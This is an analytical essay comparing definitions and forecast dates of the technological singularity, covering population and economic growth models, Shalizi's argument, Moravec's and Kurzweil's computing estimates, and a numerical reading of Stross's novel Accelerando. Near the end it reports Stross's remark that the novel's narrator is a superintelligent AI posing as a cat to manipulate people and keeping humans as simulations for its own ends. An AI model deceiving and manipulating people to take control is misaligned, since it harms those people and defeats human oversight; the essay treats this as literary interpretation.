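None of the nine meanings is based on comparing total machine and human computation. The closest idea in the survey is a model Sandberg calls "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a much lower level and eventually overtakes it. Observers might still be surprised, because they notice differences in intelligence much more readily near the human level than far below it. The model compares intelligence rather than operations per second, and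 Sandberg associates it with the emergence of superintelligence and with phase transitions.

### Exponentials and poles

Definitions by growth curve depend on how strongly a quantity contributes to its own growth. Sandberg discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is its rate of increase, g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates, and knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, called the pole. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and has no pole. If φ is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates.

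The earlier example, 1/(10 − t), satisfies the equation when φ is 2 and g is 1, and its graph is a hyperbola. It starts at 0.1 and doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, so it doubles infinitely many times before year ten. A smaller φ puts the pole much further away. For knowledge that starts at 1 and grows at first by 3% a year, the pole is 33 years away if φ is 2 and 333 years away if φ is 1.1. A small error in measuring φ can therefore move the date by centuries, and if φ is really 1, there is no such date.

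Sandberg does not dismiss a model because it has a pole, since theories of gravity have singularities too. A pole in a growth model probably means that another kind of growth will take over, or that factors missing from the model will become important. On this reading, the date of the pole is a rough upper limit on how long the trend can continue.

### The population pole of November 2026

The best-known pole of this kind comes from a study of world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual view that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. They suggested that people might be an exception, since people can communicate and cooperate against nature. A larger human population might then grow by a higher percentage each year. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ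 to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. It differs from the estimates by about 7% on average, and it goes to infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That decimal falls in mid-November, and the exact day in the paper's full title, Friday 13 November, was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday.

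The paper calls this point a "singularity" in the ordinary mathematical sense. It reports that Napoleon, using the population evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. The curve is less accurate for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to show that growth could not continue as it had. They did not expect an infinite population, and proposed cutting the birth rate by about half.

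According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway from the paper's publication to its doomsday. But growth had already slowed. The formula requires annual growth of about 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. United Nations figures in The News International's *Growing world population to be 8 billion by 15th* show that growth peaked at 2.1% between 1962 and 1965 and later fell below 1%. Population stayed ahead for decades after the slowdown began because growth in the early 1960s was faster than the curve required.

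StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year. The 1960 formula gives about 480 billion for the same day.

An economic model by Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, helps to explain why population growth followed a hyperbola and later stopped doing so. In the model, more people produce more inventions, and inventions allow the land to support more people. If all extra output feeds a larger population, leaving everyone at subsistence level, growth is proportional to the square of population, which produces a hyperbola. This feedback loop breaks once families use higher incomes for something other than more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, described the slowdown as the cancellation of a singularity. He suggested that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers,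 which would restore the loop without a higher birth rate.

### Roodman's economic model

Economic output allows for this change because it counts higher incomes as well as larger populations. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to the present. An exponential fits the series badly because output took far longer to double in ancient times than it does now, so Roodman's model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger. The model also includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for the pole, with a median of 2047.

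That date depends on faster growth than the world has had recently. The model implies growth of about 7% for 2020, whereas the most technologically advanced economies have recently grown by about 2% a year. Even if the acceleration resumes, it would start from a lower growth rate than the model implies.

Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the human system is unstable, not as a literal prediction. He thought output might shoot upwards or collapse, perhaps through environmental damage or an AI disaster. His model also shows that explosive growth can arise in conventional economic models where part of output pays for better technology and better technology raises output.

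The same history can also be modelled without a pole. Sandberg reports that Hanson fitted past world output with three periods of exponential growth, corresponding roughly to hunting, farming and industry, and that a hyperbola fitted the data less well. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first period, 909 years in the second and 6.3 years in the third. If the next transition were as large as the last two, output would double every week or two. Hanson proposed that such a transition might come in the 21st century. Unusually, his model also places singularities, in the sense of phase transitions, in the past.

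### Shalizi's long nineteenth century

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) identified the singularity with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and held that it was over by the end of 1918. (In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it.) He called this a "semi-crank pet notion" but supported it with a list of criteria.

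Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee. People's surroundings, habits of mind and social organisation changed profoundly. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion of humanity with machines. Markets and bureaucracies arose as vast, inhuman systems for processing information and expanded relentlessly. Shalizi suggested that science fiction puts the singularity in the future because people understand an age only as it ends.

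His case is strong against definitions based on upheaval or the limit of prediction. Human affairs did not continue as a farmer of 1750 knew them, and nobody in 1750 could have described the world of 1918. Anyone who defines the singularity by the size of the change has to say how much change is enough and why industrialisation fell short. His case is weaker against definitions based on accelerating change, because technology kept accelerating after 1918, and it fails against those based on infinite progress.

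Defenders of a future singularity can reply that Shalizi left out the decisive criterion, superintelligence. For Vinge, radical change without it would not be a true singularity, and Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Defenders can also use Good's argument to reply that industrialisation was self-improving technology without an intelligence explosion. Steam engines and machine tools helped people make better machines, but the designers were still humans with the same brains as before.

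Shalizi can answer part of this because, as Chalmers notes, he had argued elsewhere that general intelligence, the single factor that many psychologists infer from test scores, is a statistical artefact. If so, we may learn little from the lack of a superhuman "intelligence" in 1918, and a bureaucracy that can run a railway network too complex for any one person to grasp is arguably superhuman. But Chalmers's version of the argument needs only an ability that increases the power to create more of itself, and its defenders can ask whether markets or bureaucracies had such an ability. They spread and grew, but Shalizi does not show that each generation of them designed a better one.

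Defenders could also accept Shalizi's history and still expect another singularity. In Hanson's model, farming and industry each began with a transition, and neither transition ruled out another. The machines of 1918 were mostly mechanical calculators and punched-card tabulators, and human brains still did nearly all of the world's computation, so if Shalizi is right, the singularity happened without machine computation overtaking human computation.

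## Moravec and Kurzweil: from brain-equivalent hardware to 2045

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based their dates on estimates of computing power, whereas Shalizi could date a singularity without them. Moravec estimated when one computer would match one human brain. Kurzweil compared the combined computing power of all the computers made in a year with that of all living human brains. He expected the machines to match the brains in the early 2030s but dated the singularity to 2045.

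### Moravec's first estimates

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. At Stanford in the 1970s, he was writing a program to steer a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, but Moravec thought the computers were too slow.

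In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec compared the nervous system with the PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, in two ways. The first comparison used vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture with a million points. He estimated that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to each picture and handles ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 picture-wide operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then lowered his estimate of the gap to a factor of about 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

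For his second comparison, Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change state a thousand times a second. This gives 40 trillion bits a second, compared with about 8.5 million for the PDP-10. The ratio is nearly five million, which he described as about a million.

Moravec used computer prices to estimate when machines would match the brain. In the late 1970s, $1,000 bought a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them, costing $1 billion, would roughly equal a brain. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in five years and by another factor of ten in the next five. Computing power equal to a brain's would therefore cost $1 million in about ten years, and as little as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that.

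The 1980s ended without such a machine. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had first imagined an Apollo-scale project to connect a million chips, but by the end of the 1970s he could see nobody would pay for it. AI researchers' computers got much cheaper but stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990.

### From the retina to the brain

In the 1980s Moravec redid the estimate using the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. This thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye detects light, and its neurons pick out edges and motion in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make a similar detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

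Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used volume alone and got 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS. Scaling the same retina measurement by neuron count alone would have given 1 trillion, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

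Moravec's method estimates the computing needed to do the brain's work, which may be much less than the computing needed to simulate its cells. If 100 trillion instructions a second can replace 100 billion neurons, each neuron corresponds to 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send out 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed that efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

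Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the two should have been about equal, as they were. Moravec called that fraction plausible but had no measurement of it, and a guess of a hundredth or a third would have supported a different estimate.

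### How the dates moved

In 1989 Moravec expected the cost of a given amount of computing to keep falling a thousandfold every twenty years. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, kept that rate and described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with the computing power of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and a human in turn. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain tenfold, but computers were also improving faster.

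| Account | Brain estimate | When hardware would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | In about ten years, for $1 million |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10 million MIPS | Supercomputer in a little over twenty years, personal computer in forty |
| Moravec, 1994 | 10 million MIPS, with 30 million for a human-scale robot | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 machine in the 2020s |

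The date forecast in 1998 depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions a new $1,600 laptop that ran at more than 500 MIPS. Getting from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes nearly 18 doublings. Starting from the late 1990s, computers would have reached 100 million MIPS around 2017 if their power doubled every year, around 2025 if it doubled every eighteen months, and around 2034 if it doubled every two years. Moravec reported that it doubled every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year in the late 1990s.

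The dates also depend on how much the computer may cost. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI because, he wrote, a machine costing tens of millions of dollars had more valuable uses than imitating one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore based his date for humanlike robots on when their computers would cost about $1,000.

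Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1989 estimate sooner than he had forecast. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. By then Moravec had raised his estimate tenfold, and nobody was trying to run a mind on the Virginia Tech machines.

### What Moravec expected equal hardware to bring

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", though he did not claim that a fast enough computer would think by itself. In 1976 he had asked readers to suppose that software would keep pace, arguing that faster computers would let researchers test ideas that were then too slow to run and keep whatever worked. His own experiments took hours, and many promising ideas went untried because they would have taken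 days or weeks.

By 1998 Moravec could cite programs that had improved as computing power grew. Vision programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, complex grey patches with 10, and roads with 100. Programs for reading printed text relied at 10 MIPS on rules that programmers had written for the parts of each letter, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This is good evidence that researchers in these fields had needed more computing power. But Moravec's examples came from perception and stopped at about 10,000 MIPS, where, he wrote, "The data fades", and his estimate for the brain was 10,000 times higher.

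Moravec expected enormous consequences once machines could think as well as people. They would be cheaper than people to make and maintain, and they could work without rest in places where keeping people alive is expensive, such as outer space. Most important, they could engineer their own hardware and write their own software, so each generation would be more intelligent than the last. He wrote in 1976 that "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were.

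This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, with brain-equivalent hardware as a precondition. It does not require machines to overtake humanity in total computation. Moravec's dates mark when a computer first matches a single brain, or when such a computer becomes cheap.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil compared machine computation with that of humanity as a whole. He based the comparison on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology is an evolutionary process and that such processes advance exponentially. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) accepts that nobody can reliably predict which project or company will succeed, but argues that the overall trend is predictable. He likens it to a gas, which the laws of thermodynamics describe very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The analogy makes the trend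 seem more predictable than it is, since a gas consists of a vast number of similar molecules, while a few large companies can change the course of the computer industry.

The law involves two rates of growth. Kurzweil estimated that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would amount to about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He wrote that the power of information technology grows much faster, doubling about every year, whether measured by computing per dollar, bandwidth or capacity. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, he expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

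### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil derived his date in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, measuring computation in calculations per second (cps). *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the research group AI Impacts, traces most of the steps to particular pages.

1. One human brain is worth about 10¹⁶ cps. Several methods, including Moravec's retina method, had given between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil chose a higher figure to be cautious.
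2. Ten billion brains are therefore worth 10²⁶ cps.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
4. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005 and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
5. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so in the early 2030s the world will add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps each year, as much as all human brains have.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so the world will add 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps each year, a billion times as much as all human brains have.
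7. This will be a profound and disruptive change in what people can do, so the singularity will come in 2045.

The fifth step is a crossover, but it compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of brains. AI Impacts noticed the mismatch and thought it would make little difference in practice. Simple arithmetic supports this. If production doubles every year and nobody scraps a computer, the stock at the end of a year is about twice that year's production, so it would pass the human total only about a year before annual production did.

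### Why the crossover is not Kurzweil's singularity

In his book, Kurzweil explicitly denies that this crossover is the singularity. The computation of the early 2030s will not qualify, he writes, because it will not yet amount to a "profound expansion of our intelligence". This is despite the fact that he thinks machine intelligence will by then be more powerful than its raw capacity suggests, since machines share skills, remember accurately and can always run at full capacity. The writer most closely associated with computing crossovers therefore places the singularity more than a decade after one.

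In his 2005 essay, Kurzweil describes machines that match and then surpass human intelligence, tiny robots inside people's bodies and brains, and a merger of people with their technology. He calls all this "just the precursor". Machines will then redesign themselves faster and faster, and he places the singularity at the point where people who have not enhanced their own intelligence can no longer follow technical progress.

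Kurzweil thus defines the singularity by how fast progress is relative to the abilities of unenhanced people. His definition includes elements of Good's self-improving machines and Vinge's limit of prediction, but Kurzweil argues that people can still draw useful conclusions about life after the singularity, just as physicists know a good deal about black holes without having been inside one. He uses computing power to estimate when progress will become too fast to follow, not to define the singularity.

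### The billionfold threshold

Kurzweil uses a billionfold excess to distinguish the disruptive change of the 2040s from the early 2030s, when machine computation only equals human computation. The factor of a billion comes from dividing a trillion-dollar annual budget by $1,000 per computer. Annual production therefore reaches a billion times the human total when one such computer equals all human brains. Kurzweil does not explain why unenhanced people should lose track of progress at that level rather than at a thousand or a million times the human total.

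AI Impacts makes the same complaint. If the singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should occur when the ratio reaches a billion, or why the machines of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. The group suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. That would make 2045 the latest likely date for the singularity, not the expected one. If growth is smooth between Kurzweil's two points, a thousandfold threshold would put the singularity around 2036 and a millionfold threshold around 2041.

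Kurzweil's 2045 date also requires computing to grow faster than he says it does. The computing that $1,000 buys would have to rise from 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ cps in the mid-2040s, a factor of a billion, which means doubling about every five months. If it doubled every year, as Kurzweil says information technology does, the increase would take thirty years and push the date past 2060.

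Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shrink. He wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computing capacity were too low by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come only about eight years later. The delay would be about fifteen years for a factor of a million and about twenty-one for a factor of a billion. If computation doubled every year, these delays would be ten, twenty and thirty years. But even a billionfold rise in twenty-one years, starting in the early 2030s, would end in the 2050s.

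The figures are more consistent with a more optimistic starting point that he also gives. He thought that, with specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet, $1,000 would probably buy around 10²⁰ cps in the early 2030s. Computation per dollar would then need to grow only another millionfold, and fifteen years would be enough for that to happen by 2045. But the world would already be adding a thousand times the human total every year by the early 2030s, so the crossover would have come sometime in the 2020s, even further from 2045.

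### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's other well-known date is 2029, for human-level AI. He predicted, and bet, that by then a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer converses in writing and human judges try to tell it from a person. Daniel S. Smith, in a Times of Israel blog post, traces the prediction to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

This forecast depends on software as well as hardware. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one brain by about 2020, but he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. He expected the software methods to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he expected researchers to have effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never compared this progress, in years, with that of hardware, so his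 argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

Even if all of Kurzweil's forecasts came true, the date of the singularity would vary by about sixteen years depending on the definition. Vinge's singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human minds, would come around 2029 or soon after, because Kurzweil expects machines to quickly surpass human intelligence once they match it. A singularity defined as the crossover would come in the early 2030s, and Kurzweil's own would come in 2045. If a machine passed the test in 2029, Kurzweil would win his bet without having to say that the singularity had begun.

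### What changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, which reports on his Guardian interview about the book, confirms that he still stood by 2029 for human-level intelligence. He also made clear that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. The word refers to people's inability to comprehend so radical a change with their present intelligence, though he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens.

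Kurzweil's emphasis has shifted from the world's output of computers to the enhancement of people. The publisher's summary of his book says that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI, "enhancing our intelligence a millionfold", and calls this the singularity. In an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he had already spoken of multiplying intelligence "many millions fold" by that year. The new figure compares people with their present selves, while the earlier billion compared a year's production of machines with all human brains, so the change is not simply a correction. But because the date has stayed at 2045 while the quantity behind it has changed, it does not look like the result of a calculation.

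The blog post *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that Kurzweil's sequel still emphasises the exponential growth of computing per dollar but avoids numerical predictions about it. The post connects this to hardware improving more slowly than Kurzweil forecast in 2005. It also interprets him as believing that the singularity will result from the technologies that computing makes possible, rather than from the growth of computing capacity itself.

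## Stross: the computing crossovers in Accelerando and his later scepticism

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* came out in 2005, the same year as Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Its narrator compares the world's newborn babies with its new microprocessors and predicts a singularity. Stross had come to the subject through Moravec. *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that Moravec's writing first interested him, around 1990, in transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology.

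*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows the inventor Manfred Macx and his descendants through the twenty-first century. Its nine chapters first appeared as separate stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between June 2001 and December 2004. The book groups them into three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". Vinge classed the novel's scenario as a soft takeoff.

### The passage in "Troubadour"

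Chapter 2, "Troubadour", dates from 2001 and takes place in the 2010s. Stross's narrator interrupts the story with a bulletin on the state of the world. Women are giving birth to 45,000 babies a day, and factories are making thirty million microprocessors a day. The babies' brains and the microprocessors each represent 10²³ MIPS of processing power. Ten months later, machines will for the first time account for more than half of the processing power added each day. About a decade after that, the total installed in the solar system will approach a "critical" threshold of 1 MIPS per gram of matter. The narrator says that singularity comes next, and defines it as "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless".

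The event ten months away is a crossover in flow, because it compares what people and machines add each day. The singularity comes more than ten years after that crossover, and also after the threshold of 1 MIPS per gram, so neither of them is the singularity. For this narrator, Vinge's limit of prediction is what makes the later event a singularity. The word "critical" suggests that the 1 MIPS threshold helps to bring the singularity about, as a critical mass of uranium sustains a chain reaction, but the narrator describes no mechanism.

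A review on the website Fourmilab also describes a singularity "caused by the continued exponential growth of computational power" and likens the novel's scenario to Kurzweil's. This explains what produces the singularity but does not define it.

### Working through the figures

If 45,000 babies represent 10²³ MIPS, each brain has about 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS, some twenty billion times Moravec's 1998 estimate. The same calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ MIPS for each microprocessor, trillions of times the speed of the laptop that Moravec mentioned in the late 1990s. The date of the flow crossover depends only on the ratio between these two figures, which is roughly 670 chips to one baby.

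The novel's birth figure is far too low. About 360,000 babies are born every day, eight times as many. Even after subtracting deaths, the United Nations projections for 2026 imply that the population grows by about 190,000 a day. If each baby still counts for 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS, the human side of the comparison should be eight times larger, and chip production would need three more doublings to overtake it.

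The narrator never states the growth rate that determines how long three doublings take, but the other figures imply it. The narrator puts the mass of the planets at 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or 2 × 10³⁰ grams, so reaching a threshold of 1 MIPS per gram would require 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS. Factories adding a constant 10²³ MIPS a day would need about 55,000 years to produce that much. To produce it in just under eleven years, they would have to double their daily output about every eight months. Three doublings at that rate take two years, so correcting the birth figure would postpone the flow crossover from ten months away to nearly three years away.

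An eight-month doubling time is fast, but it is consistent with the following chapter, where the number of microprocessors per person doubles every fourteen months. If the power of each chip also doubled every eighteen months, as Moravec reported for the computers of the 1980s, total computing power would double about every eight months, though Stross may not have worked this out.

Eight billion human brains at 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS each supply less than 2 × 10²⁸ MIPS, about 1% of the total needed to reach the threshold of 1 MIPS per gram. Machines must supply the other 99%, so when the solar system reaches the threshold, they will have about a hundred times humanity's computing power. The stock crossover, which the bulletin doesn't mention, must therefore happen earlier. With an eight-month doubling time, it falls about five years after the flow crossover and five years before the threshold.

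The narrator's closing sentence is too loose to support a date. It says that the time left before "the intelligence spike" is "down to single-digit years", but the singularity comes after ten months plus about ten years, which is nearly eleven years. Perhaps the spike is a separate, earlier event, or perhaps Stross was careless. The stock crossover, about six years away, would fit, but nothing in the passage connects it with the spike.

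### Why computing per gram

The novel's odd measure of progress, computing power divided by the mass of the planets, comes from one of its characters, Manfred. Ellis, in *Morning Computer Making the Moon Compute*, quotes a speech from chapter 1 in which Manfred complains that the solar system is "dumb all over". Manfred wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars and turn them into computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible. "Just measure the MIPS per milligram", he says. "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working." For him, the ratio shows how much of the solar system is going to waste. By chapter 4, investors agree with him, and gold loses its value because it is only mass.

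On this view, the process ends when all matter thinks. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) compares that ending to Hegel's philosophy, in which history leads to a universal spirit that knows itself. The essay calls Stross a Hegelian who gets his own jokes. Computing per gram is a reasonable measure of progress towards such an end, but the natural endpoint would then be the most computing a gram can do, and 1 MIPS per gram is far below that.

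The number 1 also depends on the choice of units. If the narrator had chosen 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) per kilogram, the threshold would have been a thousand times lower and would have been reached ten doublings, or nearly seven years, sooner. The narrator does not explain in the passage why machines or people should behave differently once the average passes 1 MIPS per gram.

### Past the thresholds

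The stock crossover has already happened when chapter 3 opens, on "the eve of the third decade". Stross's narrator reports that most of the thinking power on the planet is now "manufactured rather than born" and that there are ten microprocessors for every human being. For ten chips to exceed one brain, each must have more than a tenth of a brain's computing power, which makes them at least 67 times as powerful as the chips of chapter 2. Under a crossover definition based on stocks, the singularity has arrived. The narrator doesn't use that word, and the bulletin moves on to other news, including a slump in the space industry.

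Chapter 5, "Router", takes place in the 2040s, when the solar system has about 1,000 MIPS per gram, a thousand times the "critical" threshold. Stross's narrator still uses a linear extrapolation to predict that, by the time a starship's crew gets home, civilisation will have changed as much as it did in the previous fifty thousand years. If the singularity is the point where extrapolation becomes meaningless, passing the threshold has not brought it about.

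A second bulletin in the chapter comes from "the last megasecond before the discontinuity", less than twelve days before it. The solar system now computes at 10³³ MIPS, which the narrator equates with a million billion human minds. That gives 10¹⁸ MIPS per mind, close to the figure for babies in chapter 2. About ten billion people are alive, so the solar system has about 100,000 times the computing power of their brains. The average is still about 500 MIPS per gram, as in the first bulletin. The narrator had already explained that it will not rise until somebody takes the larger planets apart, because nearly all the matter in the solar system lies beneath the surfaces of planets.

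The discontinuity seems to be the start of that work. In the next bulletin, headed "the moment of maximum change", machines have dismantled Mercury and eight in ten people have joined in the transformation. In the last bulletin, the converted matter amounts to barely a thousandth of the planets' mass but supports 10⁴² MIPS, a billion times the earlier total. Readers remember this leap in computing. One of them, commenting in the same LessWrong discussion as Stross, concluded that an "abundance of physical compute" carries society beyond human comprehension in this novel, whereas an algorithm does in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

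The narrator also uses computing to explain why outsiders cannot understand the new civilisation. Data can go in and come out, but so much computation happens inside that no outside observer could follow it. This is one way computing power could limit knowledge, though the limit applies to understanding the present as well as predicting the future. Despite this, the narrator goes on to describe the inside and reports that its inhabitants have abolished death.

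The novel's computronium computes less per gram than a human brain. A thousandth of the planets' mass is 2 × 10²⁷ grams, so 10⁴² MIPS works out at 5 × 10¹⁴ MIPS per gram. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and, at the novel's estimate of 10¹⁸ MIPS, performs 7 × 10¹⁴ MIPS per gram. Because that estimate is so high, the machines exceed human computation only by having far more mass.

Under other definitions, the singularity happened before any of this. Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, describes a "weakly superhuman entity" as an uploaded mind that runs much faster than real time, and says that the people back home are of this kind. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity. If weak superhumanity is enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense, the singularity took place some time before the discontinuity.

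### The passengers' dispute

The starship, the *Field Circus*, is about the size of a drinks can. Its 63 passengers are uploads, software copies of human minds that live in a simulation on the ship's computers. They are nearly three light-years from home and receive little more than a summary of the news. In a simulated bar, a journalist called Donna asks some of them whether they believe in the singularity and, if so, when it took place. Others give their opinions later in the chapter.

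| Speaker | When the singularity happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre, at first | Four years ago, when the uploads began running on the ship | None given |
| Su Ang | The 2010s | Manfred freed a group of uploaded lobsters, the first uploads |
| Boris, at first | Not yet | Change has not become infinitely fast, and people before the singularity cannot predict what follows it |
| Pierre, later | 6 June 1969, at 11 a.m. eastern time | Engineers sent the first data packets between two network computers, and nobody could have predicted the later world from what came before |
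| Boris, later | Never | The idea is "religious junk" |
| Glashwiecz, a lawyer | It is happening now | Everything is out of balance, so somebody will get rich |
| Amber, Manfred's daughter | Never | It is "just a brief burst of acceleration" |

Pierre's date is slightly wrong, since the first message on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was sent on 29 October 1969. He may not be serious, as he had begun by comparing the singularity with the Christian rapture, in which believers rise bodily to heaven, and had drunk a toast to "the rapture of the nerds". His argument is still hard to dismiss. He and Boris both appeal to the limit of prediction, yet their dates are more than seventy years apart. Boris assumes that the limit lies ahead of them, while Pierre points out that people before 1969 had a limit too and that everyone on the ship is living beyond it. Both can be right unless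 the definition specifies whose predictions have to fail. Shalizi's case for a singularity in the nineteenth century relies on the same ambiguity.

Su Ang replies to Boris that they are human minds running as software on a tiny ship, about to connect to a network built by aliens, and asks how he can call a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. He says that he doubts the singularity, not uploading. Neither is wrong about the facts, but they define the singularity differently. Ang counts any large enough upheaval, while Boris, in his first answer, required infinitely fast change, which no list of remarkable developments can demonstrate.

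Amber's description best fits what the narrator reports. She compares the change to cosmological inflation, the very brief period when the early universe expanded extremely fast before slowing down. The chapter's last bulletin welcomes readers to "the downslope on the far side of the curve of accelerating progress", and the novel's second part is called "Point of Inflexion". An inflexion point, where acceleration ends, is one of the nine meanings of "singularity" in Sandberg's survey. But the third part, which begins two chapters later, is called "Singularity", so Stross's headings put the singularity after the downslope.

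The passengers come from a solar system where machine computation overtook human computation decades earlier, but none of them mentions MIPS in the dispute or thinks to date the singularity from that crossover.

### The narrator and the author

The bulletin in chapter 2 should not be read as Stross's own forecast. In 2025, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended the novel as a picture of what a gradual transition might be like if no single AI took control. Stross commented that the post had missed a key point. The narrator, Aineko, "is not a cat" but a superintelligent AI that looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate. The human survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes.

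This affects how far we can rely on the figures. The bulletin opens by welcoming "human" to the early twenty-first century, and the speaker is a machine that wants something from its audience. The wrong birth rate and inconsistent countdown could therefore be the speaker's errors rather than Stross's, though they may well be his. Stross also rejected the description of the novel as optimistic. He said that most of humanity is dead by chapter 8 because human minds cannot compete with what they have created.

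### Three arguments against the singularity

In 2011 Stross published *Three Arguments Against the Singularity*, an essay for readers who had finished *Accelerando* and assumed he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He admitted he could not prove that a hard takeoff would never happen or that uploading would not work, but he thought the prospects were poor.

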